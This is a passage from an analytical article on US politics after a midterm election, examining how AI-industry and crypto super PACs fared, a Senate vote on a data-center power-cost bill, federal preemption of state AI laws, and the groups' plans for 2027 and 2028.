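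Graham must have voted to take up the bill, which was about data centers and power costs. All 100 senators voted, and the 57 in favor included four Democrats. The other 53 votes match the number of Republican senators. The vote came at about the time Andrews was attacking her as "Data Center Darline", but the bill didn't pass, so it gave her little to show voters.

Evans and Husted, the bill's leading Republican supporters, lost in November. The bill could still pass before January 3, but its supporters need three more votes in the Senate, or four once Brown replaces Husted. Democrats have little incentive to provide those votes, for the same reason that they can wait on preemption.

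A compulsory version may be the most likely AI-related law of 2027. Schumer has said he wants one, and every Senate Republican voted to take up the weaker bill. Trump has endorsed the principle, at least as a voluntary pledge. Four Republican senators would be enough to bring it to a vote. Republican senators could object that a mandatory rule takes over the states' job, but that argument would be awkward for anyone who also supports preempting state AI laws.

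### Are lawmakers still afraid of the super PACs?

White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that November's losses reduced that leverage. Brown is the best example. When he lost his seat in 2024, the crypto network Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." He returns in mid-December, having won a special election despite the industry's much larger campaign against him. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method, and its largest general election effort also failed, so its threats should have lost some force too.

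Lawmakers' statements since the election fit this view, but only loosely. Londono wrote ten days after the vote that members of the new Congress had shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" AI regulation. That is a critic's description, and many of these members had just won in a year when attacking data centers was popular. Andrews had even less reason to soften her position, since she had beaten the industry's candidate. An incumbent who avoided AI before November and then sponsored a strict bill would be better evidence.

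The opposing argument is that the money influences Congress even when the candidates it backs lose close races. Campaign Legal Center argues that election spending often shapes what successful candidates do in office, and that companies follow it with lobbying. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in primaries or safe seats, so it will know many members of the new Congress. They may listen to it, and they know what happened to Alex Bores, whom it spent money to defeat.

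Public statements are a poor test of the center's argument, because a member can decline to sponsor a bill, or ask for an exemption in a closed meeting, without commenting publicly. The center published the argument in September, and the votes that could confirm it or count against it won't come until 2027.

Both arguments can be partly right, because stopping a federal law takes much less support than passing one. Opponents of a strict AI bill need 41 senators to block it, and Republicans will hold 44 seats. If the bill passed and Trump vetoed it, 34 senators or 146 House members could sustain the veto. The industry probably has enough allies in Congress to do that, and would have had them without spending anything on Graham.

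Passing preemption is much harder than blocking a law. It takes 60 senators and the cooperation of Democratic leaders, and some of the new Democratic members won by attacking the industry. The election therefore did more damage to Leading the Future's chances of passing the national law it says it wants than to its ability to block one it dislikes. Investors may have expected a larger effect. Smith connects a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology stocks in the days after the midterms to the new Congress, though it may have had other causes.

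### What will the networks do next?

Leading the Future started with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left, according to Stan. That would pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, which is enough to worry a state legislator thinking of running for Congress but not enough to fight dozens of close races in 2028. Greg Brockman has said he has no plans to give more, so a larger effort would depend on Andreessen Horowitz or new donors. The super PAC's next full report to the FEC, due at the end of January, may show whether any new donors have given.

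Building the Future's plans are less clear. The New York Times reported before the election that the data center industry wanted to show its strength ahead of 2028, but Building the Future lost the only race it entered. No budget or list of candidates for 2028 appears to be public. The group could get involved in races sooner, because Build American AI created it to support and oppose state as well as federal candidates, Curi reported. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, elects its whole legislature in November 2027.

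Build American AI has the most definite plan for the coming year. It told Curi in August that its data center campaign would expand as state legislatures wrote bills for their 2027 sessions. The campaign includes advertising, research and organizing local supporters. It can continue without a friendly majority in Congress because states and counties make most of the decisions about where data centers go and who pays for their power.

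The group's message has also moved closer to its opponents' demands. According to Curi, supporters of data centers hope voters will accept the projects if the industry pays its own costs, brings in local tax revenue and gives communities a choice. Andrews also promised communities a choice. The difference between the two positions will become clear when a county rejects a data center, as several in South Carolina already have, and the developer asks the state legislature to overrule it.
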